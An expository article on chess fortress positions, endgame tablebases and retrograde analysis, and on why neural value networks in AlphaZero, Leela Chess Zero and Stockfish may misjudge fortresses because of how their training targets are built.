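# Fortress positions and endgame tablebases as tests of chess value networks

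## Chess engines, fortresses and the question they raise

A chess engine is a program that plays chess and estimates which side is winning. The strongest engines make that estimate with a neural network, and no human player can match them. But they have a known weakness in fortresses, which are positions where one side is far ahead in material (its pieces and pawns, each counted at its usual value) but cannot win because the other side keeps a barrier that nothing can break. Engines have often rated such positions as easy wins. Before engines had neural networks, they made this mistake because programmers had set the value of each piece. It is harder to find out what a trained network has learned, and fortresses are one way to investigate that.

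A fortress can involve very few pieces. Chess players name each square by its file, a to h from White's left, and its rank, 1 to 8 from White's side of the board. In one example, White has a king on g6, a pawn on h6 and a bishop on f1, and Black has only a king on h8, in the corner. The pawn is two steps from h8, where it would become a queen, and a king and queen easily beat a lone king. White is four points ahead in material, but the position is a draw no matter whose turn it is.

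White cannot checkmate the Black king on h8 because no White piece can attack that square. The bishop moves diagonally, so it always stays on light squares, and h8 is dark. The White king could attack h8 only from an adjacent square, and two kings may not stand side by side. The pawn captures diagonally, so it does not attack the square in front of it. If White takes away every square around the Black king, Black has no legal move but is not in check, and the game is drawn by stalemate.

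White has thirteen legal moves here. In standard notation, K means king, B means bishop, a square alone, such as h7, means a pawn move, and a plus sign means check.

| White plays | Black's reply | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| h7 | none | Stalemate: the White king covers g7 and guards the pawn, and the pawn covers g8 |
| Bc4 | none | Stalemate: the bishop now covers g8 |
| Any of the six other bishop moves | Kg8 | The king goes back to h8 on its next move, or at once if White gives check |
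| Kf7 | Kh7 | Black captures the pawn next move, and a bishop and king cannot force checkmate |
| Kf6, Kf5, Kg5 or Kh5 | Kg8 | The Black king stays beside the corner and steps back in when White approaches |

Only the other bishop moves cause Black any difficulty. Suppose White plays Bd3, Black replies Kg8, and White pushes the pawn to h7 with check. Black has to return to h8, because Kf8 would let the pawn promote. Any bishop move is now stalemate. Some of White's king moves are also stalemate, and the rest either lose the pawn or let the Black king out to g7, where it still guards h8.

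An endgame tablebase, a computed table of the exact result of every position with a given small set of pieces, confirms the draw. Tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces. Bojun Guo finished the seven-piece set after five months of computing, according to *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by Lichess, the free chess site that hosts them.

If the bishop starts on e1 instead of f1, White wins with the same material. The bishop now moves on dark squares, so Bc3+ drives the king from h8 to g8, h7+ drives it to f8, and the pawn promotes with check. Adding material to the original position, however, can make no difference. With six pawns on the h-file, White would be nine points ahead, the value of a queen, but the game would still be a draw, as the Lichess blogger BigBrainChess_08 notes in *The Wrong-Coloured Bishop*.

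### Material, the drawing rules and what makes a fortress

Chess players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The king has no point value because losing it loses the game. The count is a rule of thumb, but a very good one, because a player with an extra rook can normally force the win of more material, then promote a pawn to a queen, then give checkmate. Engines traditionally give their estimates in the same units, so +4 means an advantage worth about four pawns.

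A fortress breaks the chain at some point. The stronger side's pawns are blocked with no way to break through, its king cannot get in, and the defender always has a harmless move. That move matters because chess does not allow a player to pass, and zugzwang, in which a player would be safe if they could pass but must make a damaging move, decides many endgames. In the corner position, Black's king moves between h8 and its neighbouring squares, and when White takes the last of those squares away, the result is stalemate.

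In another fortress, a rook can hold out against a queen if it stands on its own side's third rank, guarded by a pawn on the second rank, with the king beside the pawn. The enemy king cannot cross the rook's rank, and the queen cannot make progress alone. At New York in 1924, Emanuel Lasker saved a game with a knight against a rook and a pawn by moving the knight back and forth between two squares. Fortresses also occur with many pawns on the board. In a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and Hazai, Black offered his queen and White took it. Black's pawns then locked the whole board, and White could not break through despite having a queen against a bishop.

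Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, gave that locked position to Rybka, one of the top engines of the period. Rybka put White about 6.8 pawns ahead, and its estimate varied by no more than 0.06 of a pawn whether it searched 2 single moves ahead or 20. In a won position, the estimate should rise as the engine searches further, because the win comes closer. Here, deeper search found the same extra material but no progress.

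Human judgement is also unreliable. In 1959 Norman Whitaker gave up a rook for a knight to reach an ending with a rook against a queen and pawn, which he declared a draw. Tablebases show that the queen wins by force in 19 moves, starting with the one check that exploits an unguarded rook. For more than a century, experts also believed that a knight could hold out against two bishops by setting up a barrier in one corner and, when the bishops broke it, another in the next, but the knight usually cannot. It can be very hard to tell by eye whether a barrier is a fortress or just takes a long time to break.

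The laws of chess do not mention fortresses, but they include rules for ending a game in which neither side is making progress. Under the laws that the international chess federation put into force in January 2023 (FIDE, 2022), stalemate ends the game at once. So does a dead position, in which neither side could checkmate by any series of legal moves, such as king and bishop against king. The corner fortress is not dead, because Black could still blunder with Kf8, so White may play on. But a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, and at the fifth the game is drawn without a claim.

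Under the 50-move rule, a player may claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. After 75 moves each, the draw is automatic. Engines track this with a half-move clock, which counts single moves by either side and returns to zero at every capture or pawn move. A player can claim a draw when the clock reaches 100. The rule stops White from shuffling forever in the corner position, but White could not win that position even without the rule.

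### How engines judge a position

Programmers long handled the corner fortress by coding it as an exception. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Wrong Color Bishop and Rook Pawn*, it is one of the positions that an engine's evaluation has to include explicitly because search would not judge them properly. Crafty, an older engine whose source code the DragonFly BSD operating-system project keeps online, checks for such cases, where one side "seems to be ahead, but has no actual winning chances".

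The exception needs care because the wrong bishop does not guarantee a draw. With the White king on f3, bishop on e4 and pawn on h5 against a Black king on f6, White wins if it is White's turn, because the Black king arrives too late. Uri Blass proposed a rule for this, which the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces as code. The rule counts the steps each king needs to reach the promotion square and the steps the pawn needs. It adds one to the defending king's count if the attacker has the move, and one to the pawn's count if the defending king stands on the pawn's file. The rule treats the position as a draw if the defending king's count is smaller than both of the others.

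In the corner position with White to move, the defender's count is 1, the White king's is 2 and the pawn's is 3, so the rule predicts a draw. With the Black king on f6, the defender's and the pawn's counts are both 3, and the rule correctly predicts no draw.

Modern engines rely on training instead of lists of this kind. A value network takes a position and estimates the result of the game. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, which the engine uses to decide where to search first. Search tries out moves, replies and further replies, and estimates the resulting positions. An engine therefore has two estimates of any position. The raw value comes from the network before any search, and the searched value draws on many later positions. The two can differ a great deal, so a test of one does not test the other.

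Google DeepMind used AlphaZero to show in 2017 that a network could learn chess from self-play (games against itself), starting with only the rules. A single network supplies both the move probabilities and the value, a number from -1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a win. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of moves and averages the values found in it. Much of its playing strength comes from that search. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) puts AlphaZero's Elo rating about 1,000 points lower when it picks moves using only the network's move probabilities. At that gap, the stronger player should score more than 99% of the points. DeepMind never released the program, so almost all tests of it come from the company's own researchers.

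Volunteers began Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, in 2018 to reproduce AlphaZero's method in open-source code, and their computers played the training games. Like AlphaZero, Leela combines a policy, a value estimate and tree search, though its networks have changed a good deal since 2018. Anyone can download a network and read its raw value for any position, so Leela is the natural subject for outside researchers. It is also very strong, and was Stockfish's opponent in most of the finals covered by the Stockfish 16 announcement.

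Stockfish comes from the older tradition of fast search, and people wrote its evaluation by hand for most of its history. In 2020 it adopted a small neural network of a type called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update its previous calculation instead of starting again, which makes the network very fast. The Stockfish team reports a speed of over 500 million positions a second for version 18 on the best hardware, and Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18. Stockfish has no policy network. Its value network does less computation per position than Leela's, but Stockfish searches far more positions. The two projects are not fully independent as test subjects, since the Stockfish team credits part of the accuracy of version 14's network to a collaboration with Leela's developers.

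### Material or winning

These networks are trained to predict how games turn out, or to match the estimates of an engine that has searched, and are never told to count pieces. But material and winning go together in nearly all games, and a side with an extra rook usually wins. A network that had only learned to add up the pieces would therefore do well on most one-sided positions. So would a network that had learned what makes a position winnable, and scores on ordinary games would not distinguish the two. The first network would be using material as a proxy for winning, meaning a quantity that usually goes with it but can diverge from it.

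In a fortress, a material advantage does not lead to a win. A pure piece-counter has to give the same value to the two corner positions, with the bishop on f1 and on e1, while a network that tracks the result should give a value near 0 for one and near 1 for the other. The question is whether the errors that value networks make in fortresses show that they learned material as a substitute for winning.

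A network that gives a fortress a high value may be counting pieces, or it may weigh king safety, blocked pawns and the reach of each piece sensibly but err because its training included almost no fortresses. Zahavy and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind. They suggest that puzzle positions can be out of distribution for an engine, meaning unlike its training positions, and they point out that humans can solve most of them despite being much weaker players. Both explanations predict an error in the corner position with the bishop on f1, but they predict different results elsewhere. A piece-counter should go wrong wherever material and result disagree, even in endgames that were common in its training, whereas a network short of examples should improve once it trains on more of them.

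## What a chess value network is trained to predict

A network can learn that a fortress is a draw only if its training data includes fortresses with the right result. For AlphaZero, this required games it played against itself to reach fortresses and end in draws. Stockfish's network learns largely from estimates produced by engine searches, so an engine's wrong estimate of a fortress can enter its training data.

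### AlphaZero's training loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that started with a network with random parameters and played chess against itself. Before each move, the program ran a tree search of 800 simulations, each of which followed one line of play and evaluated the position it reached. The search gave every legal move a probability, π, equal to the share of simulations that had tried it, and the program picked its move at random with those probabilities. It also added noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it would explore moves it would otherwise neglect.

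Each finished game had a final score *z* under the rules of chess, which was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. The researchers stopped games that ran past a maximum length and counted them as draws. Every position in a game took its score from the final result, seen from the side to move, even if the decisive mistake came 40 moves later. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the training data for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero descends, as triples of a position, the search's move probabilities and the final score. Each training step samples triples from recent games.

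For a sampled position *s*, the network outputs move probabilities *p* and a value *v*. Gradient descent, a procedure that nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the error, then works on a single number, the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the game's final score and the value *v*. The second is smallest when *p* equals π, so it trains the network to match the search's move probabilities. In the third, θ stands for all the parameters, and the constant *c* sets the strength of a penalty on large ones, which helps stop the network from memorising its examples. Only the first term compares *v* with a target, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes it as pushing *v* "to fit the observed game outcome".

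AlphaZero's chess run used 44 million games and 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions in all. The latest version of the network always played the new games. AlphaZero had no endgame tablebase, so it kept a game's result even when perfect play would have led to a different one.

### Predicting games and judging positions

Suppose a position comes up in 100 games, of which White wins 70 and draws 30. A value of 1 costs nothing on the wins and 1 on each draw, so the average squared loss is 0.30. A value of 0 costs 0.70. A value of 0.7 costs 0.21, and no other value does better. In general, if *m* is the average score,

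average of (*z* − *v*)² = (*m* − *v*)² + variance of *z*

The variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average, and *v* doesn't affect it, so the loss is lowest when *v* equals *m*. Silver and colleagues write this aim as *v* ≈ E[*z*|*s*], the expected final score given the position.

That expected score describes the program's own games, whereas the true result is the win, draw or loss that follows when both sides play perfectly. Philipp Wimmer's seminar report on the earlier program AlphaGo uses separate symbols for the network's output, the expected result under the program's own play and the result under perfect play. AlphaGo used the network's output to estimate the expected self-play result, which in turn approximated the true one. The network's output can differ from the self-play average if training included too few examples or if the network cannot distinguish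 two kinds of position. Even if the network predicts that average exactly, the average can differ from the true result because the players make mistakes.

Chess involves no luck, so two perfect players would get the same result from the starting position every time. Self-play results vary, and Haque, Wei and Müller infer from this in *On the Road to Perfection* (2022) that even the best programs of this type still make mistakes. Most experts believe that perfect chess is a draw. Yet according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), the project's strong networks of that time gave the starting position only about a 58% chance of a draw. If the experts are right, the other 42% is the predicted chance that a mistake will decide the game.

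The corner fortress with the bishop on f1 shows how large the gap can be. Suppose White waits with bishop moves, avoiding stalemate and threefold repetition. Whenever the Black king is on g8, Black can return to h8 or blunder with Kf8, which lets the pawn promote. Black faces this choice every second move, or 25 times in 50 moves. A search quickly finds the promotion and gives Kf8 few simulations, but a program that picks its moves at random from the search will still occasionally play Kf8.

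| Chance of Kf8 at each choice | Chance that Black holds for 50 moves | Average result for White | True result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.93 | 0 |
| 2% | 60% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.02 | 0 |

If Black slips 2% of the time, the best possible *v* is 0.40. A network that outputs 0.40 correctly predicts the average result, even though the position is a draw with best play. Its value should fall as the 50-move limit approaches, because AlphaZero's inputs include the number of moves without progress. With the half-move clock at 80, Black has five choices left, and White's average result drops to 0.10. So the value may fall in a fortress because of the clock alone, even if the network has not recognised the barrier.

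The stronger side can err too. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, describes a 2008 game in which Rybka was ahead in material against Hikaru Nakamura in a closed position. Rybka made a bad move to avoid a draw by repetition and lost. If a program cannot yet win a difficult won endgame, its games will train the network to evaluate that endgame as drawish.

Self-play corrects some of this. As the program defends better, its fortresses hold more often, and the average result moves towards 0. But this works only for fortresses that the program keeps reaching. A defender whose network rates a fortress as lost has no reason to steer towards it, so the games that would correct the value may be rare.

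Like AlphaZero, Leela deliberately plays some weaker moves in training games for variety. Leela Chess Zero reports that the developers have tuned how often this happens, and that a program called the rescorer adjusts the stored data to remove the effect of these blunders. The rescorer can also replace game results with tablebase results. The effect of the engine's unintentional mistakes is harder to remove when no tablebase covers the position.

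### The price of missing a rare fortress

After the opening, chess positions seldom repeat exactly from one game to another, so in practice *v* is an average over positions that the network treats as similar. For example, White might be far ahead in material in a group of such positions and win 98% of them, while Black holds a fortress in the other 2%.

The best single output for the group is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98. The squared error is 0.02² = 0.0004 on a won position and 0.98² = 0.9604 on a fortress, which is nearly as bad as calling a certain draw a certain win. But fortresses make up only 2% of the group, so the average squared loss is 0.98 × 0.0004 + 0.02 × 0.9604 = 0.0196.

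A network that told the fortresses apart perfectly would lower its average loss on the group by that 0.0196. If the group makes up one training position in 1,000, the average loss over all training positions falls by 0.0000196. An error of 0.01 in the value of every training position would add 0.0001, about five times as much. A tiny improvement in ordinary positions would therefore reduce the loss more than learning to recognise these fortresses.

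| Share of fortresses in the group | Best single value | Error on a fortress | Average loss in the group | Loss per training position overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.00009 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.0000196 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 |

As fortresses get rarer, the error on each one grows while the total cost of the errors shrinks.

Even a small reward could affect what AlphaZero learned, because it trained on so many positions. At these rates, its 2.9 billion training positions would include about 57,000 fortress positions from the group, or one in every 12 training steps. That might be enough to learn a simple and common type, such as the wrong bishop in the corner. But a fortress that holds for 50 moves can supply 100 nearly identical positions, so the 57,000 could come from fewer than 600 games, spread across many kinds of barrier.

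The network might not distinguish positions that have the same material, or it might fail only when they also have similar pawn structures and king positions and differ in just one detail that holds the barrier together. The best output is 0.98 in both cases, so the calculation does not assume that the network counts pieces.

### Leela's win, draw and loss outputs

Leela's early networks, like AlphaZero's, gave the value as a single number, counting a draw as half a win. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that this number, an expected score, does not show how likely a draw is. An expected score of one half could mean a dead draw or a wild position that either side might win. Since July 2019, all Leela networks have had separate outputs for the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

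One sample output in the post gives 39.5% for a win, 32.4% for a draw and 28.1% for a loss. On AlphaZero's scale this is 0.395 − 0.281 ≈ 0.11, which looks nearly level even though about two games in three should have a winner. The post also compares two drawn games from the final of the 17th Top Chess Engine Championship. In game 53, Stockfish's evaluation was 0.0 from move 22 onwards, but Leela estimated the chance of a draw at below 50% until move 50 and gave both sides real winning chances. In game 71, Leela predicted a draw from early on.

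These outputs make fortress errors easier to interpret. A value of 0.5 on AlphaZero's scale might mean 50% wins and 50% draws, which is a reasonable output when a position may or may not be a fortress. It might also mean 75% wins and 25% losses, which would suggest that the network does not detect the possibility of a draw at all. But these outputs do not change what the network learns from. In the group of lookalike positions, the best outputs are 98% win, 2% draw and 0% loss, so the fortress still looks like a win.

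Leela gained another output in 2020, which predicts how many single moves remain in the game. In a won position this number should shrink as the stronger side makes progress. Like the value, it is a prediction about the training games, which may have ended sooner or later than they would have with perfect play.

Haque and colleagues distinguish Leela's T networks, which train by self-play, from its J networks, which train on the T networks' game records. The J networks were stronger, and Leela used them in tournaments. A J network's value estimates the result of a game between T networks, so it would also rate a fortress as winnable if T networks had often failed to hold it.

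### What Stockfish's network learns from

For an NNUE network like Stockfish's, developers usually build the training target from two ingredients. One is the score that a search gave the position, and the other is the result of the game. Both use a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, with a draw at 0.5. A function called a sigmoid converts the search score from pawns to this scale. A setting called lambda, λ, controls the mixture:

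target = λ × converted search score + (1 − λ) × game result

The developer of the Arasan engine, who posts as jdart on the chess programming forum TalkChess, explained the λ setting in *NNUE — Newbie Questions*. The network trains only on search scores at λ = 1 and only on game results at λ = 0. In a 2023 thread, *Choice of loss function to train a neural network evaluation*, jdart's understanding was that Stockfish was then using λ = 1.

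The choice of λ matters for fortresses. Suppose a search rates a drawn fortress at several pawns ahead, which converts to 0.98, and the game is then drawn. The target is 0.5, the correct value for a draw, with λ = 0, but it rises to 0.86 with λ = 0.75 and to 0.98 with λ = 1. At λ = 1 the game result has no effect on the target, so a network that outputs 0.98 for the fortress fits its training data exactly.

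The search that labels the training positions can come from another engine. In June 2021 Stockfish adopted a network trained on Leela's data, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021). Connor McMonigle, an engine developer, wrote in the TalkChess thread *NNUE training set generation* that Leela labeled most of the positions used to train Stockfish 14's network. When Stockfish's developers released version 17, they still described Leela's data as essential to their training. If Leela overrates a fortress, Stockfish's network can therefore learn the same error.

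More accurate labels do not always make a stronger network. In *Games for Training NNUE*, a 2023 thread, the engine developer Andrew Grant reported that the best networks came from games in which the engine searched 40,000 positions per move, and that doubling that number made the networks weaker. Developers judge a network by the games it wins, so positions that rarely arise have little effect on how they rate it.

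Developers choose the loss function by the same standard. Matthijs Tijink's 2026 thread *why is mean-squared-error used as a NNUE loss function* points out that squared error on a sigmoid output almost ignores examples on which the network is confident and badly wrong. If the output is *q* and the target is *t*, the correction to the network is 2(*q* − *t*)*q*(1 − *q*). For a drawn fortress with a target of 0.5, an output of 0.98 gets a correction of about 0.019, one fifth of the roughly 0.094 for a milder error of 0.75. Cross-entropy, a loss that compares probabilities, avoids this because its correction is *q* − *t*. But when Cosmo Bobak tried it in another engine, the engine played about 6 Elo points weaker over more than 9,000 test games.

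Stockfish began with cross-entropy, moved to squared error and now raises the error to the power 2.5, with some corrections. Tomasz Sobczyk, a Stockfish developer, described the choice in the same thread as "just whatever works in practice". A higher power gives large errors more weight. Without the corrections, the best single value for the 98% group would fall from 0.98 to about 0.93, which is still far from a draw.

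The choice of positions also affects how closely a network follows material. In August 2020, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived page of the Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish used its new network only when material was fairly balanced and used the hand-written evaluation for other positions. Fortress tests of that version would often have measured the hand-written evaluation instead of the network. A network that evaluates every position must also handle the many lopsided ones that a search reaches when it tries bad moves.

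Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, explain why such a network needs unequal positions in its training. They worked with Chinese chess, using 44,000 games between masters and 30,000 between engines. They warn that if a dataset contains only level positions, the engine will give away two rooks and still evaluate the game as even. They recommend that at least 40% of the positions have one side ahead by more than a pawn. This makes sense for ordinary play, but it also gives the network many examples in which extra material means a high score and very few in which it does not.

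They also keep only quiet positions, in which no capture, check or fork is about to change the material balance. They drop a position if its evaluation before search differs by more than 0.6 of a pawn from its evaluation after a search of captures, or by more than 0.7 from its evaluation after a fuller search. A misjudged fortress easily passes this test. Rybka's evaluation of the locked Petrosian–Hazai position hardly changed with deeper search, so such a filter would accept the position as quiet and keep its large score for White.

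Datasets may also leave out the moves that would show whether a fortress holds. Gian-Carlo Pascutto's *Stoofvlees Training Data* comes from the engine that won the World Computer Chess Championship in 2023 and 2024. Each record holds a search score, the final result and the number of single moves left in the game. Pascutto notes that long endgames and drawn games are under-represented. Only about 4 of the 233 gigabytes of the engine's own data are labelled as games played to the end, without early resignation or adjudication, in which the organiser stops a game and awards the result. If a game stops because the engines agree that White is winning, a position where Black has a fortress is recorded as a White win before Black can show that the fortress holds.

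## How endgame tablebases establish the true result

Networks learn from game results and engine scores, and both can be wrong about a fortress, so a fair test needs the true result, which depends on neither. Nobody can compute the true result for most positions, but a tablebase lists it for every position with few enough pieces. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, define a blunder as a move that makes the true result worse for the player who makes it. They avoided engine scores because an engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result. Haque, Husna and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, use much the same definition to count Leela's mistakes in endings with few pieces.

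### Working backwards from checkmate

A search that looks forward from the current position usually has to stop somewhere and estimate. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman proposed going the other way, from finished games back to earlier positions, a method known as retrograde analysis. For one set of pieces, the program does the following:

1. List every legal position, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
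2. Mark a position as a loss if the side to move is in checkmate.
3. Mark a position as a win if the side to move has at least one move to a position that is a loss for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as a loss if every legal move leads to a position that is a win for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. Every position still without a mark is a draw.

Captures and promotions lead to a different set of pieces, so the program looks up their results in tables that it has already finished.

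The endgame of king and rook against king (KRk) has few enough positions to follow. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the result when there are no pawns, so the program needs to consider the Black king on only ten squares. With at most 60 squares for the White king and 62 for the rook, there are at most 37,200 arrangements for each side to move. The table below traces one checkmate backwards.

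| Pass | White pieces | Black king | To move | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | King g6, rook f8 | h8 | Black | Loss: checkmate |
| 1 | King g6, rook f1 | h8 | White | Win: Rf8 is checkmate |
| 2 | King g6, rook f1 | g8 | Black | Loss: Kh8 is the only legal move |
| 3 | King h6, rook f1 | g8 | White | Win: Kg6 leads to the position from pass 2 |

The rook could have reached f8 from any of the seven other squares on the f-file, so the first pass finds seven winning positions from this one checkmate. Losses are harder to establish because every move has to lose. If the rook were on e1 in the second pass, the program would leave the position unmarked until a later pass, because Black could also play Kf8, after which White would have no immediate checkmate.

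The longest wins in this ending take 16 moves. After the program has found them, some positions are still unmarked. If it is Black's move with the White king on h6, the rook on g1 and the Black king on h8, Black is stalemated. If it is Black's move with the White king on a1, the rook on g7 and the Black king on h8, Black can take the rook. These positions are draws because neither side can force checkmate from them. A fortress is counted as a draw for the same reason, and the program does not need to check for a barrier or count material.

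According to Lichess' *Op1*, a program that builds all the eight-piece tables must finish the endings without pawns first, then those with one pawn, and so on up to six. Assuming that every pawn becomes a queen would save a great deal of time. A rook and three pawns against a rook and a pawn requires tables for 175 eight-piece endings if pawns can become any piece, but only 8 if they always become queens. However, some results would then be wrong, because occasionally only promotion to a lesser piece gives the best result.

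A second program can check a finished table for consistency. For example, if a position is a win in three single moves, it must have a move to a loss in two. Even so, the first six-piece table, which a Dutch group computed in 1987 for one arrangement of pawns, had a few errors in rare positions (Müller and Haworth, 2013, *Rook versus Bishop*). Damaged files are another risk. Guy Haworth once saw lost positions come up as draws and wins, and the errors disappeared when he installed the same software and tables on a second computer. He advises users to verify their files with a checksum, a short code that changes if the data does.

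### Distance to the win and the 50-move rule

A player who knows only that a position is a win could keep choosing moves that preserve the win without ever reaching checkmate. Most tablebases therefore also store a distance, commonly measured in one of three ways. Distance to mate is the number of moves to checkmate. Distance to conversion is the number of moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win, whichever comes first. Distance to zeroing adds any other pawn move that keeps the win as an endpoint, because captures and pawn moves both reset the half-move clock to zero.

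The best move can depend on which of these distances the winning side minimizes. Suppose White has a king on b6 and a queen on c2, Black has a king on b8 and a rook on d1, and White is to move. Qc7+ forces Ka8, and Qa7 is then checkmate, so the distance to mate is two moves. White can instead take the rook immediately, so the distance to conversion and the distance to zeroing are both one move, but this delays checkmate until the third move. Both moves win, and the result is what matters for testing a value network.

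Two sets of tables that engines and researchers use, Gaviota and Syzygy, made different choices:

| | Gaviota | Syzygy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest endings | 5 pieces | 7 pieces |
| Distance | To checkmate | To the next capture or pawn move |
| 50-move rule | Ignored | Taken into account |
| Possible results | 3 | 5 |
| Size of the five-piece tables | 7.0 GB | 0.98 GB |

Syzygy stores the result and the distance in separate files. The result files are small enough for an engine to consult constantly during a search. The larger distance files help it choose a move once the game itself reaches a position in the tables.

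Syzygy uses five results because the 50-move rule can turn a win into a draw. Haworth gives the scale from the point of view of the side to move. A value of +2 is a win and −2 is a loss, even if the losing side tries to claim a draw. A value of 0 is a draw. A value of +1, which chess programmers call a cursed win, means that the side to move could force checkmate if the rule did not exist, but the opponent can claim a draw first. A value of −1, or a blessed loss, is the same situation seen from the losing side.

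The five results assume that the half-move clock is at zero. Suppose White needs 11 single moves to win a piece, counting both sides' moves and the capture itself. White succeeds if the clock starts at 89 or lower. If it starts at 90, Black's fifth reply brings it to 100, and Black can claim a draw before White captures. At the 2024 World Rapid Championship, Hikaru Nakamura was one move from checkmating Alexander Donchenko, whose only legal move was to block a check with his rook. That move would have completed the 50 moves, so Donchenko claimed a draw. A test of a value network therefore has to specify the clock as well as the position of the pieces.

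The fifty-move rule affects more positions as the number of pieces grows. The longest wait for a winning capture or pawn move is more than 80 moves in endings with up to five pieces, more than 240 with six, and more than 510 with seven.

### Two bishops against a knight

Tablebases corrected a long-held belief about the ending of two bishops against a knight (KBBkn), which also shows how much the fifty-move rule can matter. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which the knight stands one square diagonally in from a corner, with its king beside it. They concluded that the bishops could not win there, and later authorities agreed. NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*, a note on a change to Stockfish's code, quotes the grandmaster Jonathan Speelman, who in 1981 called the position "probably a draw".

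In 1983, Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, asked the endgame expert John Roycroft which five-piece ending to compute, and Roycroft recommended two bishops against a knight. Thompson's table showed that the bishops generally win if the 50-move rule is ignored, as Müller and Haworth recount. The win takes 45 moves from the position Kling and Horwitz published, counted to checkmate or the capture of the knight. From the most difficult starting position, the bishops need 66 moves to win the knight and 78 to checkmate.

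The bishops win by stopping the defender from setting up again in another corner. That takes precise play over dozens of moves, and every long win passes through a barrier of this type. The barrier holds only temporarily, so the position is not a fortress.

The longest wins are still draws under the current laws of chess. Suppose the bishops need 60 moves to win the knight and the 50-move count stands at zero. Gaviota lists the position as a win, and Syzygy lists it as a win that the 50-move rule turns into a draw. For a few years around 1990, the international chess federation allowed 75 moves in this ending, which is enough for every win. In 1992 it went back to 50 moves for all endings, which made the 60-move win a draw again. It is still a win in correspondence chess, where players may claim tablebase results regardless of the 50-move rule.

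Even the 45-move win can run past the fifty-move rule's limit of 100 single moves without a capture or pawn move if too many have already been played. If White has the bishops and moves first, White's 45 moves and Black's 44 replies make 89 single moves, so the count must be at 11 or lower when White begins. József Pintér, defending with the knight, used the rule to draw against David Bronstein in 1977. He set up the barrier on move 71 and again on moves 90 and 112, then claimed the draw on move 117.

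Anderson and colleagues found that the 50-move rule made almost no difference to their study of blunders in human games. It would make a large difference to a test built around two bishops against a knight, because many positions in that ending are wins in tables that ignore the rule and draws in tables that apply it. If the test used tables that ignore the rule, correct evaluations by a network that had learned from games under the rule could be counted as mistakes.

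Tablebases have also shown that some supposed wins are draws. Theory held that a queen with pawns on the g-file and h-file would beat a lone queen, but Müller and Haworth report that the defender usually draws if the king is well placed.

### Seven pieces and part of eight

Researchers at Moscow State University finished seven-piece tables on the Lomonosov supercomputer in 2012. These gave the distance to mate and took up 140 terabytes, but they have been offline since a ransomware attack in 2021. The version in general use is the Syzygy set from 2018, which Lichess describes as the first free seven-piece tablebase. It covers about 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes and uses a format that Ronald de Man created.

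There are about 90 times as many positions with eight pieces as with seven. De Man, posting as syzygy (2026) in *Tablebase suggestion*, estimated that the largest tables without pawns would need a computer with 37.2 terabytes of memory. If one side had two identical pieces, the table would need half that, still far more than an ordinary computer has. Lichess says that the complete eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

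In 2025, however, Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas put part of the eight-piece set online. Their tables include only positions with at least one opposing pair, meaning a White pawn and a Black pawn in each other's way on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, so a position stays in the set until a capture reduces it to seven pieces, for which tables already exist. The program can therefore ignore all other eight-piece positions and still get exact results.

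This restriction greatly reduces the work, because an opposing pair of pawns can be placed in only 120 ways (15 on each of the eight files), compared with 48 × 47 = 2,256 for two pawns placed freely. The tables hold about 500 trillion positions, only 1.3% of all those with eight pieces, but they cover about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. They suit research on fortresses well, since many fortresses depend on blocked pawns. The tables omit the most lopsided endings, in which one side has only a king and a pawn.

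Even the Lichess server uses material as a proxy, to guess which side is winning before it looks up a result in these tables. The developers originally based this guess on material, then improved it by counting material after a one-move search. The server needs one lookup if the guess is right and two if it is wrong. A drawn position always takes two. A wrong guess slows the lookup only slightly, because the final result comes from the tables.

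### Fortresses beyond the tables

Most famous fortresses have more than seven pieces, as do many positions in the Penrose set, the 53 fortress and blocked positions on which Google DeepMind tested AlphaZero in 2023. Their labels depend on human argument or engine analysis unless the partial eight-piece tables cover them.

A human argument can be as good as a tablebase if it identifies a closed set of positions. Three conditions must hold:

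- The defender is not in checkmate in any position in the set.
- On the attacker's turn, every legal move leads to another position in the set or to one that the defender can already be shown not to lose.
- On the defender's turn, at least one legal move does the same, or the position is stalemate.

If all three conditions hold, the attacker can never force checkmate, because the defender always has a safe reply. The set of drawn positions in a tablebase has this property too, but a person can sometimes find a much smaller set that is enough to prove one draw.

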